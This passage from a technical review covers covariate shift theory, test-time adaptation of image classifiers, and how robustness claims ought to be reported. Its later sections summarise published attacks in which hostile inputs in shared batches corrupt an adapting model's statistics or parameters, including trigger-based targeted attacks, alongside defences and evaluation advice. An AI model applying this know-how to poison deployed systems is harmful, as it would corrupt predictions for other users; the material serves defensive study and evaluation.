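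5. Always report the frozen model's score, on the source as well as on every target. *Tempora* (2026), which evaluates adaptation under time limits, also includes unadapted inference as its baseline.
6. Repeat the whole comparison, including the tuning, with new random choices. Report each target separately, so that an average gain cannot conceal a target on which the method did harm.

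## When unlabelled test inputs help and what they can guarantee

The benchmarks don't explain why unlabelled target inputs help on some tasks and not on others. Two theoretical results show that a developer facing covariate shift can ignore these inputs and lose almost nothing if the model can represent the true labelling rule, but is bound to fail by ignoring them if it can't.

### When source data are enough

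Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models with a fixed number of parameters, $d$. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed source labels most probable. A model is well-specified if some choice of parameters reproduces the true $p(y\mid x)$ exactly, and misspecified otherwise. Ge and colleagues prove that for well-specified models, maximum likelihood on the source data, without weights or target inputs, is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor.

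A model with one parameter shows where their error rate comes from. Suppose that $y = \beta x$ plus noise of variance 1. With $n$ source examples, the estimated slope has a variance of about $1/(n\,\mathbb{E}_S[x^2])$, because inputs far from zero reveal the slope more clearly. A slope that is wrong by $e$ adds $e^2\,\mathbb{E}_T[x^2]$ to the squared error on the target. Multiplying the two gives an added error of

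$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}_S[x^2]}.$$

If typical inputs are three times as large in the target as in the source, the developer needs nine times as many examples.

With several parameters, a matrix called the Fisher information replaces $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$. The source matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the source data determine each combination of parameters, and the target matrix $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much the target error depends on it. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the target risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

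$$c\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without shift, the trace equals $d$. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an average excess below $\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/(50n)$ for every true parameter value in a small region. This lower bound holds for each fixed pair of input distributions, so it applies even to a method that knows the target distribution exactly.

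In the linear regression example, the source features are independent and normal, and the target shifts their means by a vector $\alpha$. If their spread stays the same, the trace is $d + \lVert\alpha\rVert^2$. For ten features that each shift by half a standard deviation, the trace is 12.5, compared with 10 without a shift, so 1,000 source examples are about as informative as 800 from the target. With importance weighting, the same shift would reduce the effective sample size to about 82.

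The theorem guarantees only that other methods using the same source labels cannot do much better, so the target error may still be high. It also has conditions that large neural networks may not meet. The number of examples must exceed a threshold that grows polynomially with the number of parameters, the source must vary in every direction the model uses, and the training loss must have a single minimum. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. That seems plausible, but the theorem still does not cover a network with more parameters than training examples.

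### Fitting a line to a curve

Weighting matters when the model is misspecified. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$, source inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and target inputs are normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The developer fits a straight line by least squares.

On the source, the curve falls on the left and rises on the right, so the best line is flat, $y = 1$. On the target, most inputs lie on the rising side, and the best line is $y = 2x$. As the developer collects more source examples, an unweighted fit approaches the flat line, which has a mean squared error of 2 on the source and 7 on the target. With exact importance weights, the fit approaches $y = 2x$, which has an error of 7 on the source and 2 on the target.

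If the developer fits a quadratic instead, the weighted and unweighted fits both approach $y = x^2$, and weighting only adds variance. The trace for the unweighted fit is 6.5, compared with 3 if there were no shift. The corresponding quantity for the weighted fit is $e$ times as large, about 17.7. If the labels contain noise of variance 1, 1,000 source examples leave an avoidable target error of roughly 0.007 without weights and 0.018 with them. Both are negligible compared with the errors of the straight lines, so a better model class helps far more here than better weights.

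Flexible models can have this problem too. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows this for kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves depending on the kernel. The paper proves that the fitted function converges to the function in the class that is closest to the truth on average over the inputs, where the weights determine how much each input counts. If the class contains the truth, the fit converges to the truth under any weights. If it does not, for example because the class contains only smooth functions and the true function jumps, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the source, which may be a poor one for the target.

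A more flexible model class reduces the problem because it can approximate the truth more closely. A developer can check for problems by fitting the model with and without weights. If the two fits differ by more than sampling noise can explain, either the model is misspecified or the estimated weights are wrong. This comparison needs labelled source data and target inputs, but no target labels. It is less informative for deep networks, where the effect of weights can fade during training, as explained earlier.

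### When ignoring the target guarantees failure

Ben-David and Urner (2014) prove in *Domain adaptation* that every proper learner needs data from the target in some cases, even with unlimited labelled source data. A proper learner must output a classifier from a class fixed in advance. A developer might face this restriction because a customer insists on a simple scoring rule.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates their example, which works just as well on a line. The inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ have the correct labels yes, no and yes. The allowed classifiers are thresholds, which answer yes on one side of a cut-off and no on the other. Each input makes up a third of the source. The target is either an even mix of $0$ and $1$ or an even mix of $0$ and $-1$.

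A threshold can classify $0$ and $1$ correctly, or $0$ and $-1$, but not all three points. Each target therefore has a perfect threshold, but every threshold has error at least $1/2$ on one of the two targets. A learner that knows all three labels but nothing about the target can only guess which threshold to output. A single nonzero unlabelled input from the target identifies it, and the chance that seven such inputs are all $0$ is below 1%.

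This does not contradict Ge and colleagues, because no threshold reproduces the labelling rule on all three inputs, so the model is misspecified. The restriction to thresholds is also essential, because a lookup table of the three labels would be perfect on either target without any target inputs. The survey describes how a flexible model can help when the final classifier must be simple. The developer trains the flexible model on the source, uses it to label a sample of target inputs, and fits the simple classifier to those. The target inputs determine where the simple classifier has to be accurate.

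### How many inputs, and when labels are worth more

A few target inputs are enough with three possible values, but the number can be enormous in general. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove this for a problem that looks very easy. The learner knows that one of two classifiers, "always yes" or "always no", is perfect on the target. It also knows that no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. Even so, to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the source and target samples together must contain at least

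$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,N}$$

inputs, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs.

In the hard case, half of the $N$ inputs have the label yes, in no discernible pattern, and the source covers all of them evenly. The target covers either the yes half or the no half. A single labelled target input would show which, but without one the learner can tell only if some target input also appears among the labelled source inputs. Such coincidences are rare until the sample sizes reach about the square root of $N$. With 64 yes-or-no features and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the formula requires about 3.3 billion inputs.

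*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) fairly objects that the theorem shows only that some covariate shift problems are hard, not that all are. Real inputs usually resemble others with the same label, so a learner does not need inputs to match exactly. But smoothly varying labels do not fully remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner prove a similar lower bound for them, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

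They also describe a method that provably benefits from target inputs. It divides the input space into small boxes, discards the source examples in boxes that contain no target input, and trains on the rest. If the classes are separated by a margin $\gamma$ and the source covers the relevant boxes well enough, the method needs no more labelled examples than ordinary supervised learning. The number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows with the number of boxes, which is roughly $(\sqrt{d}/\gamma)^d$ for $d$ features. With a margin of 0.1, there are about 200 boxes for two features and $10^{15}$ for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when there are very few features.

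Target labels can be far more useful than target inputs, depending on how thinly the source covers the target. Kpotufe and Martinet measure this coverage with the transfer exponent. If the exponent is 2, each halving of the radius around a target input can cut the share of source inputs within it, relative to the share of target inputs, to a quarter. As Gogolashvili and colleagues report, Kpotufe and Martinet proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier can learn without weights at the best possible rate, which depends on the exponent. Target labels add little when the exponent is small, because the source already supplies enough labelled neighbours. When it is large, a modest number of target labels can help more than a very large source sample. The WILDS satellite images may be an example of a large exponent, since true labels for the extra images raised accuracy a lot and the images alone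 hardly did.

### A learner that may abstain

So far, the target inputs have served to improve a classifier. They can also support a guarantee about its error, provided that the learner may refuse to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a model of this kind called PQ learning, after their symbols for the source and target distributions. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $A$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

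$$\Pr_{x\sim p_S}[x\notin A] \;+\; \Pr_{x\sim p_T}[x\in A \text{ and } h(x)\neq f(x)] \;\leq\; \varepsilon.$$

Under the definition, the target inputs can differ from the source inputs in any way, but $f$ must be the same for both and belong to a known class.

The guarantee limits abstentions only on the source, because the learner should abstain everywhere on a target that is entirely unlike the source. The target's abstention rate can exceed the source's by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. If the target is the source with 10% infrared photographs mixed in, this distance is 0.1, so a learner that abstains on at most $\varepsilon$ of source inputs abstains on at most $10\%+\varepsilon$ of target inputs.

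In such a guarantee, $\varepsilon$ is a limit on mistakes as a share of all target inputs, so the error rate among the inputs the system answers can be higher. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the system answers only 40% of inputs, up to 12.5% of its answers could be wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled source examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the source inputs in $A$ but disagrees with it on many of the target inputs in $A$. At the start, $A$ contains every input.
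3. Remove from $A$ every input on which the two classifiers disagree.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such classifier.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with $h$ on almost all the source. If the two disagreed on many of the remaining target inputs, the search would not have stopped, so $h$ must be right on nearly all of those inputs.

Suppose the true label is "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it, and the source examples are labelled "yes" from 3 to 5 and "no" below 2 and above 7. The learner can safely classify everything except inputs between 2 and 3 or between 5 and 7, because the interval could start anywhere in the first gap and end anywhere in the second.

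The learner needs the target inputs because a target can repeat any input that a classifier is known to get wrong. That input may look normal by itself and be detectable only by its frequency in the target. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a version of the guarantee holds when an attacker chooses the test inputs after seeing $h$ and the training data. In a small experiment, they also trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm that ignores the source labels achieved high accuracy on the letters it classified and rejected mostly capitals.

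The guarantee requires more data than learning without shift does to reach the same error. In standard learning theory, the error without shift falls roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the complexity of the class. For PQ learning it falls only as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this. Leaving out constants and logarithms, $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$ give an error of 1% without shift and 10% with it. Rejectron must also repeatedly find the best-fitting classifier in the class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when abstentions would fall mainly on one group of people, as with a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces.

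### Certificates for a whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for a single decision about the whole target instead. The learner again receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier $h$. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

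- Soundness: if it accepts, then $\Pr_{x\sim p_T}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\leq\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the definition by always rejecting.

Acceptance therefore gives a guarantee about the target error, but a learner may reject a target even when the classifier would do well on it or the shift is small. Suppose the true label depends on one feature, and an unrelated feature varies twice as much in the target as in training. A learner may reject this target even though a classifier that ignored the second feature would make no more mistakes than before. After a rejection, the developer still has a classifier but no certificate for it, and needs other evidence, such as labelled target data.

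Their most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of $x_1^2x_3$. It rejects if any of the target's moments up to degree $k$ is not close to the corresponding moment of the source distribution. Otherwise, it fits the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the source and target moments match up to a high enough degree, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. The true rule is not itself a polynomial, so Klivans and colleagues require two polynomials that are close to each other on the source, one never above the rule and one never below it. Such a pair exists for small decision trees and for halfspaces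 (classifiers that draw one flat boundary) if the source distribution is one of a few standard ones, such as the normal.

This requires far fewer samples than testing whether the two distributions are identical, which can require exponentially many. But the number of moments up to degree four still grows quickly, from 1,000 with ten features to 4.6 million with 100. For some classes the test is impractical, because certifying monotone functions of $d$ yes-or-no features, for example, takes time exponential in $d$, although ordinary learning without shift is considerably faster.

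The requirement for a standard source distribution is hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if the source can have any distribution, certifying a whole target is computationally equivalent to PQ learning. One direction is intuitive, since a PQ learner can reject the target whenever it would abstain on too many of the target's inputs.

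For the other direction, they use the fact that a learner that rejects has detected some difference between source and target. They repeatedly use such differences to split the input space, until nearly all the target inputs fall either in regions where the learner accepts and supplies a classifier, or in regions with almost no source inputs, where the new learner abstains. The original learner might reject a target with 10% infrared photographs as a whole, while the new learner still gives guaranteed answers for the ordinary photographs.

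Because of this equivalence, known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to certificates. Certifying halfspaces for arbitrary sources is at least as hard as an old problem in learning theory with no known efficient algorithm. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that a developer can avoid this obstacle by requesting labels for chosen inputs before seeing the test set, instead of relying on a random source sample.

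### Noisy labels and neural networks

These definitions assume that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. With noisy labels, the guarantees depend on how well one classifier can do on source and target together. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan define

$$\lambda = \min_{h}\,\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big],$$

and weaken soundness to an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$. They prove that no learner can avoid a term proportional to $\lambda$. This weakens the certificate considerably, because nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without target labels. For PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues assume a known $\eta$ such that some classifier errs on at most a fraction $\eta$ of both distributions. They show that a learner cannot in general bring errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, that is about 10%.

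Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend certificates from yes-or-no classifiers to neural networks that make numerical predictions in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. Their efficient algorithm compares kernel features instead of moments. It covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, for source distributions that are bounded and well behaved. These networks are far smaller and simpler than those in the benchmarks of earlier sections. Developers cannot currently obtain such a certificate for a large image or language model.

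### Certificates that need no test inputs

A developer can also offer a guarantee without seeing any target, by limiting how far the target may be from the source. Under covariate shift, a classifier's chance of a mistake on each input stays the same and lies between 0 and 1, so

$$R_T(h)\;\leq\;R_S(h)+\mathrm{TV}(p_S,p_T),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the input distributions. A classifier with an 8% source error therefore has an error of at most 13% on every target within a distance of 0.05. This is a level 1 result, and it covers targets that nobody has sampled.

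The bound is much less useful for large shifts. In the running example, the share of type B inputs rises from 20% to 80%, which is a distance of 0.6. The bound is then 68%, although the true error is 17%. An accepted certificate from testable learning would have no such penalty, because it depends on how the specific target affects the class of classifiers, but it applies only to the target the learner tested.

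The customer also has to know whether the target is within the stated distance, which again requires target inputs. With many features, even a large sample may not be enough to estimate total variation. Older theory instead uses a distance that counts only differences the class of classifiers can detect. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* describes bounds that add this distance and $\lambda$ to the lowest error the class can achieve. Estimating this distance takes fewer samples, but known algorithms need exponential time to compute it even for halfspaces, and $\lambda$ is still unknown.

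### What unlabelled data can check

The guarantees in this section rest on different assumptions, and unlabelled target inputs can test only some of them.

| Assumption | What a developer can check without target labels |
|---|---|
| The source covers the target | Partly: large gaps are visible, small ones may not be |
| The weights are moderate | Approximately, from the estimated effective sample size |
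| Low-order moments match | Yes, with enough inputs |
| The model can represent the true rule | Partly, from errors on held-out source data and from weighted and unweighted fits |
| One classifier does well on both distributions | No |
| The labelling rule is unchanged | No |

Whether a correction helps or does harm can depend on the last row. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that two tasks can give the learner identical data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other.

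For example, suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Each allowed classifier labels inputs "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which gives the wrong label to 10% of source inputs and mislabels every target input as "no". With weights, only source examples above 0.9 count, so the best threshold is 1, which correctly labels every target input "yes".

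If the labelling rule is unchanged, the weighted classifier is perfect on the target and the unweighted one is always wrong. If the target's labels have changed to "no", the reverse is true. The developer has the same data in both cases, so they cannot tell from it which classifier to use.

A small random sample of target labels can test a certified error bound. Suppose a certificate gives an upper bound of 5% on a model's error, and the developer labels 60 randomly chosen target inputs. The model would make seven or more mistakes on them about 3% of the time if its true error were 5%, and about 97% of the time if it were 20%.

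## Attacks through the inputs a system adapts to

Rejectron's guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses the test inputs. The adaptation methods that developers can run on large networks have no such guarantee, and attackers can exploit their updates, a risk that a frozen model doesn't have.

A hostile image sent to a frozen model can get a wrong label, but it doesn't affect the labels on other images. An adapting model computes each answer partly from other inputs, which may come from other people. If a company uses an adapting model to sort photographs from many customers in shared batches, a hostile customer's uploads can change the labels on other customers' photographs.

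### How one input changes another's label

The simplest attack changes the normalisation statistics. In the camera example, the new camera's images had the values 4, 4, 6 and 6 in one channel, and the batch mean of 5 separated the two classes. If an attacker adds a fifth image with a value of 15, the mean rises to 7, all four original images fall below it, and the network puts them all in the first class. If ten images in a batch of 200 were the attacker's, those ten would need an average value above 25 to have this effect. That is extreme for a single channel, but a real network normalises many channels in many layers, and small shifts can add up.

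An attacker can also exploit updates to the learned parameters, and the damage can outlast the batch that caused it. For example, an attacker could send the all-dog batches that made the earlier classifier call every cat a dog, and each photograph would look normal. Pseudo-labels are similarly vulnerable, because an image that the model confidently mislabels becomes a training example for the wrong class.

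### The measured harm

Wu, Jia and colleagues (*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, 2023) tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 corrupted images. In each trial they picked a benign image and a wrong label at random, then designed malicious images in the same batch to make the model give the benign image that label. When 5% of the batch was malicious, the attack succeeded in 93–99% of trials on ImageNet-C, depending on the adaptation method, but in only 23–26% on CIFAR-10-C. Raising the share to 20% increased the success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 83–93%. The attacker did not need to know which of the six methods the victim used, because the attack disturbs only the normalisation statistics, which all six recompute.

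The attack can also make predictions worse in general. With 10% hostile images on ImageNet-C, Tent's error on the benign images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. To avoid notice, an attacker can try to keep the other images' labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% hostile images, this version still succeeded in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other benign images fell by only about two points. The changes to the hostile images can also be almost invisible. On ImageNet-C, such changes to 32 of the 200 images were enough for nearly 100% success.

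These results assume a powerful attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can read the other images in the batch, perhaps with an insider's help. Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see the other images and used noisy training images as stand-ins. On one type of corruption in ImageNet-C, the attack's success rate against Tent fell from 92% to 52% with five hostile images, but only from 100% to 92% with ten. Assigning images to batches at random did not further lower the success rate with ten.

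### A more limited attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies still assumed the attacker had too much access. The current parameters are on the operator's servers, a cloud service does not normally show users each other's uploads, and a flood of queries from one account could trigger an alarm. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and starting parameters, as anyone would with a public model, but not the updated parameters. The attacker sees only their own inputs, must attack while the system is running, and can supply only part of the input stream. To keep up with the updates, the attacker trains a copy of the model to imitate the class probabilities the service returns.

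The table shows the error rate, in per cent, on benign images from CIFAR-10-C. The second column is for Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted to these rules. The last two are for new attacks by Su and colleagues, one using inputs that leave the model very uncertain and the other using inputs it confidently mislabels. The unadapted network had an error rate of 43.8%.

| Method | No attack | Earlier attack | Uncertain inputs | Confidently mislabelled inputs |
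|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.0 | 21.9 | 72.4 | 52.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Wu and colleagues' earlier attack does little damage under these rules, except to Tent. This may be partly because it works through the statistics of the current batch, while Su and colleagues aim to corrupt the model's parameters. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than previously believed. That is fair for CoTTA and ROID, which both average the model's parameters over time, but not for Tent or robust pseudo-labels, which did much worse than the unadapted network under the worst attack. The damage was smaller on ImageNet-C, where Tent's error rose from 63.5% to at most 78.0%, still below the unadapted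 network's 82.1%.

Keeping the updated parameters secret gave almost no protection. The attack with uncertain inputs raised Tent's error to 73.9% when the attacker used the imitation and to 73.6% when the attacker had the real parameters.

### Defences and newer attacks

Su and colleagues also added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. The table again shows the error on benign images from CIFAR-10-C.

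| Method | Uncertain inputs | Confidently mislabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Also ignoring uncertain predictions | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Also requiring consistency between altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Also averaging the parameters over time | 19.8 | 20.2 |

With all three defences, the error falls almost to the 19.7% that Tent has without an attack. But this result is for the same two attacks as before, and an attacker who knew about the defences might design a better one.

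Wu and colleagues' defences limit how far the statistics can move. One mixes the batch's statistics with the source's, giving the source a weight of 60%. With adversarially trained networks (those trained on deliberately altered images), this reduced the attack's success on ImageNet-C to about 20% when 10% of the batch was hostile. Accuracy fell only a little, but a larger number of hostile images can still overcome the defence. Another defence, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with the median, because a few extreme values usually move the median much less.

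An operator can also completely prevent one image from affecting the predictions for another by adapting to each image separately and then resetting the model, as MEMO does. Wu and colleagues exclude such methods from their study for this reason, but note that these methods usually perform worse than those that use a batch. Giving each customer separate batches and a separate copy of the model also stops customers from affecting each other, but a customer with few images then has the small-batch problem described earlier.

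*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a less noticeable attack that works entirely at test time and makes the model mislabel only inputs with a particular trigger. The model's other predictions stay close to normal, so monitoring average accuracy would probably not reveal the attack. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, in which many clients personalise a model as they use it. It cites earlier studies as evidence that a few poisoned inputs can substantially degrade adaptation, but that claim needs qualifying given Su and colleagues' results for CoTTA and ROID.

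*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a defence on streams in which 0% to 100% of each batch is adversarial, and plots accuracy against this share. The comparison includes a non-adapting baseline. This curve is more useful to an operator than a result at one attack rate because it can show how much contamination makes adaptation worse than leaving the model alone. The evaluator should still score clean and adversarial inputs separately, since a single average cannot show whether the attack harmed users who sent clean inputs.

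### Adaptation as a defence

Some researchers have proposed adaptation as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model err. The attacker must choose an input before the model updates, so the update might undo the attack. Evaluators measure such a defence by its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on adversarial examples. The standard alternative is a frozen network trained on adversarial examples.

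DENT, a relative of Tent proposed in 2021, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points when tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed for frozen models. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on seven such networks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. They measured a gain of 21 to 27 points under AutoAttack, but between −0.6 and 2.4 points under the strongest of their own attacks for each network. With 1,000 test images, a difference of about a point could be due to chance.

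Chen and colleagues removed most of the apparent gain with a fairly simple change. They attacked the frozen network, but looked for images that it would misclassify with high confidence, and then gave those images to DENT. Lowering the entropy of a confident mistake only makes the model more confident in it. AutoAttack does not try to increase confidence once the label is wrong, so many of its images probably lie close to the decision boundary, where a small update can correct them.

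Attacking other defences required simulating the adaptation. The attacker runs the update on a first set of altered images, looks for images that fool both the original and the updated model, and repeats the process with a growing collection of models. The attacker targets the whole collection because an attack on only the latest model may fail once the defence adapts again. Chen and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training (DANN) as a defence, retraining the model on each set of attacked images. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% when the attacker targeted one updated model at a time and 5.5% when the attacker targeted the whole collection.

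In a test on a deep network for traffic signs, a version of Rejectron let some adversarial images through and rejected images with harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness. This shows that the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to this network. It does not contradict the theorem, which covers classifiers of limited complexity.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine defences other than DENT and found that all of them were less robust than the original papers had reported. Seven of the nine try to clean the input before classifying it, and two alter the network's internal computation, so the results are more relevant to optimising at test time in general than to learning from a batch. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the nine, in per cent.

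| Defence | Original claim | Re-evaluation | Frozen model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Cleaning by consistency between altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Changing the input to raise confidence | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Cleaning with an attack detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Stabilising the internal features | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |

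The third defence could not have worked, because raising a classifier's confidence in its current answer does not change the answer. It only disrupts attacks that rely on confidence scores. Under an attack that used only labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. The test of the fifth defence was misleading because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails to fool the frozen model, so most of the supposedly attacked images were unaltered. Robust accuracy was 60.9% on these images and fell to 52.2% when the images were properly altered.

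Four of the nine defences scored below the robust model they started from. Three of these fell by only one or two points, so it is safer to conclude that they did not help than that they did harm. In slides on the same study, Croce and colleagues say defences built on ordinary networks may provide some robustness, but less than adversarial training.

### Retraining with fresh randomness

Chen and colleagues did find one procedure that kept a clear gain in robustness under all their attacks. Whenever a new set of inputs arrives, the defender repeats adversarial training with new random numbers, which the attacker cannot know in advance. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 45.3% for the frozen network to 54.1% under the strongest attack they tried. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it rose from 86.6% to 94.3%.

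They attribute the gain to the secret randomness. Images designed to fool one network do not reliably fool another that started from different random values, even if both were trained the same way. The result is so far weak evidence that test inputs contain information that helps against attacks. The method also requires a full training run for each set of inputs, and a stronger attack might reduce the gain. If the operator reuses a retrained network, attackers may learn about it from its answers, as Su and colleagues did with their imitation model.

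### The threat model a robustness test must state

An evaluator should attack the whole procedure, including its updates, because a test of the starting model can miss both kinds of failure. Croce and colleagues recommend transferring attacks from the frozen model, trying attacks that need only the system's outputs, and, where possible, attacking the complete defence with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence uses randomness, the attack should average over many draws. If an attack designed for the defence does worse than a generic one, the evaluator has probably set up the attack badly.

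The result applies only to the kind of attacker the evaluator tested, so the report should state:

- who can submit inputs, how many, and what share of a batch or stream one person can supply;
- whether the attacker knows the adaptation method, the starting parameters, the current parameters or the random numbers;
- whether the attacker can see other users' inputs, and whether the service returns probabilities or only labels;
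- who controls the order of inputs and the batches they go into (Chen and colleagues report that DENT failed completely when the attacker could choose the order);
- whether users share statistics or updated parameters, and when the system resets them;
- whether the score counts errors on the attacker's own inputs, on other users' inputs, or both.

The evaluator should report the frozen model's error under the same conditions, and the adapting system's error without an attack.

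Suppose a hospital's system accepts images only from its own scanners, adapts to one night's scans and returns to the original model every morning. An outsider would first have to get images into the hospital's network, and any damage to the parameters would last at most one night. A public photo service might run the same software on batches of strangers' uploads and never reset the model. Its operator would need a separate test that puts hostile images in the stream and measures the error on everyone else's images.

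## What a robustness claim must say about the data used

The hospital and the photo service could advertise the same error rate for the same software, and a buyer could not tell from the number which conditions the developer had tested. The data-access statement supplies the missing information. (A later section covers how an auditor verifies it.)

### Which target inputs the developer used

The developer should state the access level first, from 1 (nothing from the target) to 4 (test labels or scores). If the level is missing, a buyer may assume a system adapted to one target will do equally well on any other. The level covers every stage of development, including pretraining. A developer who built on another company's model often cannot know what that company trained it on, and in that case should write "unknown" instead of "none".

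Next, the claim must include the source, dates and number of target inputs. "We adapted the system to the customer's photographs" could mean 2,000 photographs from every camera over a fortnight or 50 from one camera on one afternoon. The dates matter because targets change too. A sample from June contains fewer night-time photographs than one from December, and a buyer who sees no date will probably assume the sample is recent. The number can mislead if the inputs are nearly identical, since 2,000 frames from one street's video contain much less information than photographs of 2,000 streets.

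The developer must state whether the model was adapted on the same inputs it was scored on, or on near-copies of them. If it was, a buyer who needs immediate answers should not rely on the score. For example, if a camera takes a picture every second and the developer splits the pictures at random, almost every picture in the held-out set has a near-copy in the adaptation set. Splitting by date, camera or patient largely avoids this.

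### What the inputs changed

A robustness claim should list everything that depended on target inputs. This could include the network's parameters, its normalisation statistics, the importance weights on source examples, the prompt, a decision threshold, or the choice of settings or checkpoint (a saved version of the model). Writing only "We did not train on target data" is not enough, because it sounds as if the target had no influence on the system. A developer could honestly write that after recomputing the normalisation statistics on the test inputs, which more than halved the error in the Tent experiments without any training.

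The buyer needs to know whether the developer set any confidence threshold before or after adapting the network, and on which data, though this is easy to forget. Suppose a system sends a photograph to a human reviewer whenever its confidence is below 90%. Rusak and colleagues found that self-training on ImageNet-C increased the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points. After such an update, many more mistakes may pass the 90% threshold without review, even if the network's overall accuracy has improved.

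Developers must describe how they chose their settings in the same detail. Rusak and colleagues point out that some of the methods they compared with their own came with no explanation of how the settings were chosen. They also found that entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling both collapse after too many passes through the data. A developer must therefore report the number of passes and, if they stopped at the best moment, explain how they recognised it.

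### Which labels and scores the developer saw

If the developer used test scores to identify the best moment, the result is level 4 (oracle selection). The statement should give the number of target labels and test scores that anyone on the development team saw, when they saw them, and how many versions they scored. Otherwise, a buyer may take "unsupervised adaptation" to mean that no labels were used at any stage.

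A robustness claim should disclose every target label the developer checked, even if there was only one. In Ben-David and Urner's hard case, a learner with a single target label can answer a question that could otherwise require billions of unlabelled inputs. Most real problems are less extreme, but the example shows that even a few labels can matter too much to leave out. The developer should also disclose scores they saw and ignored, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a score influenced a decision.

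### How the test ran

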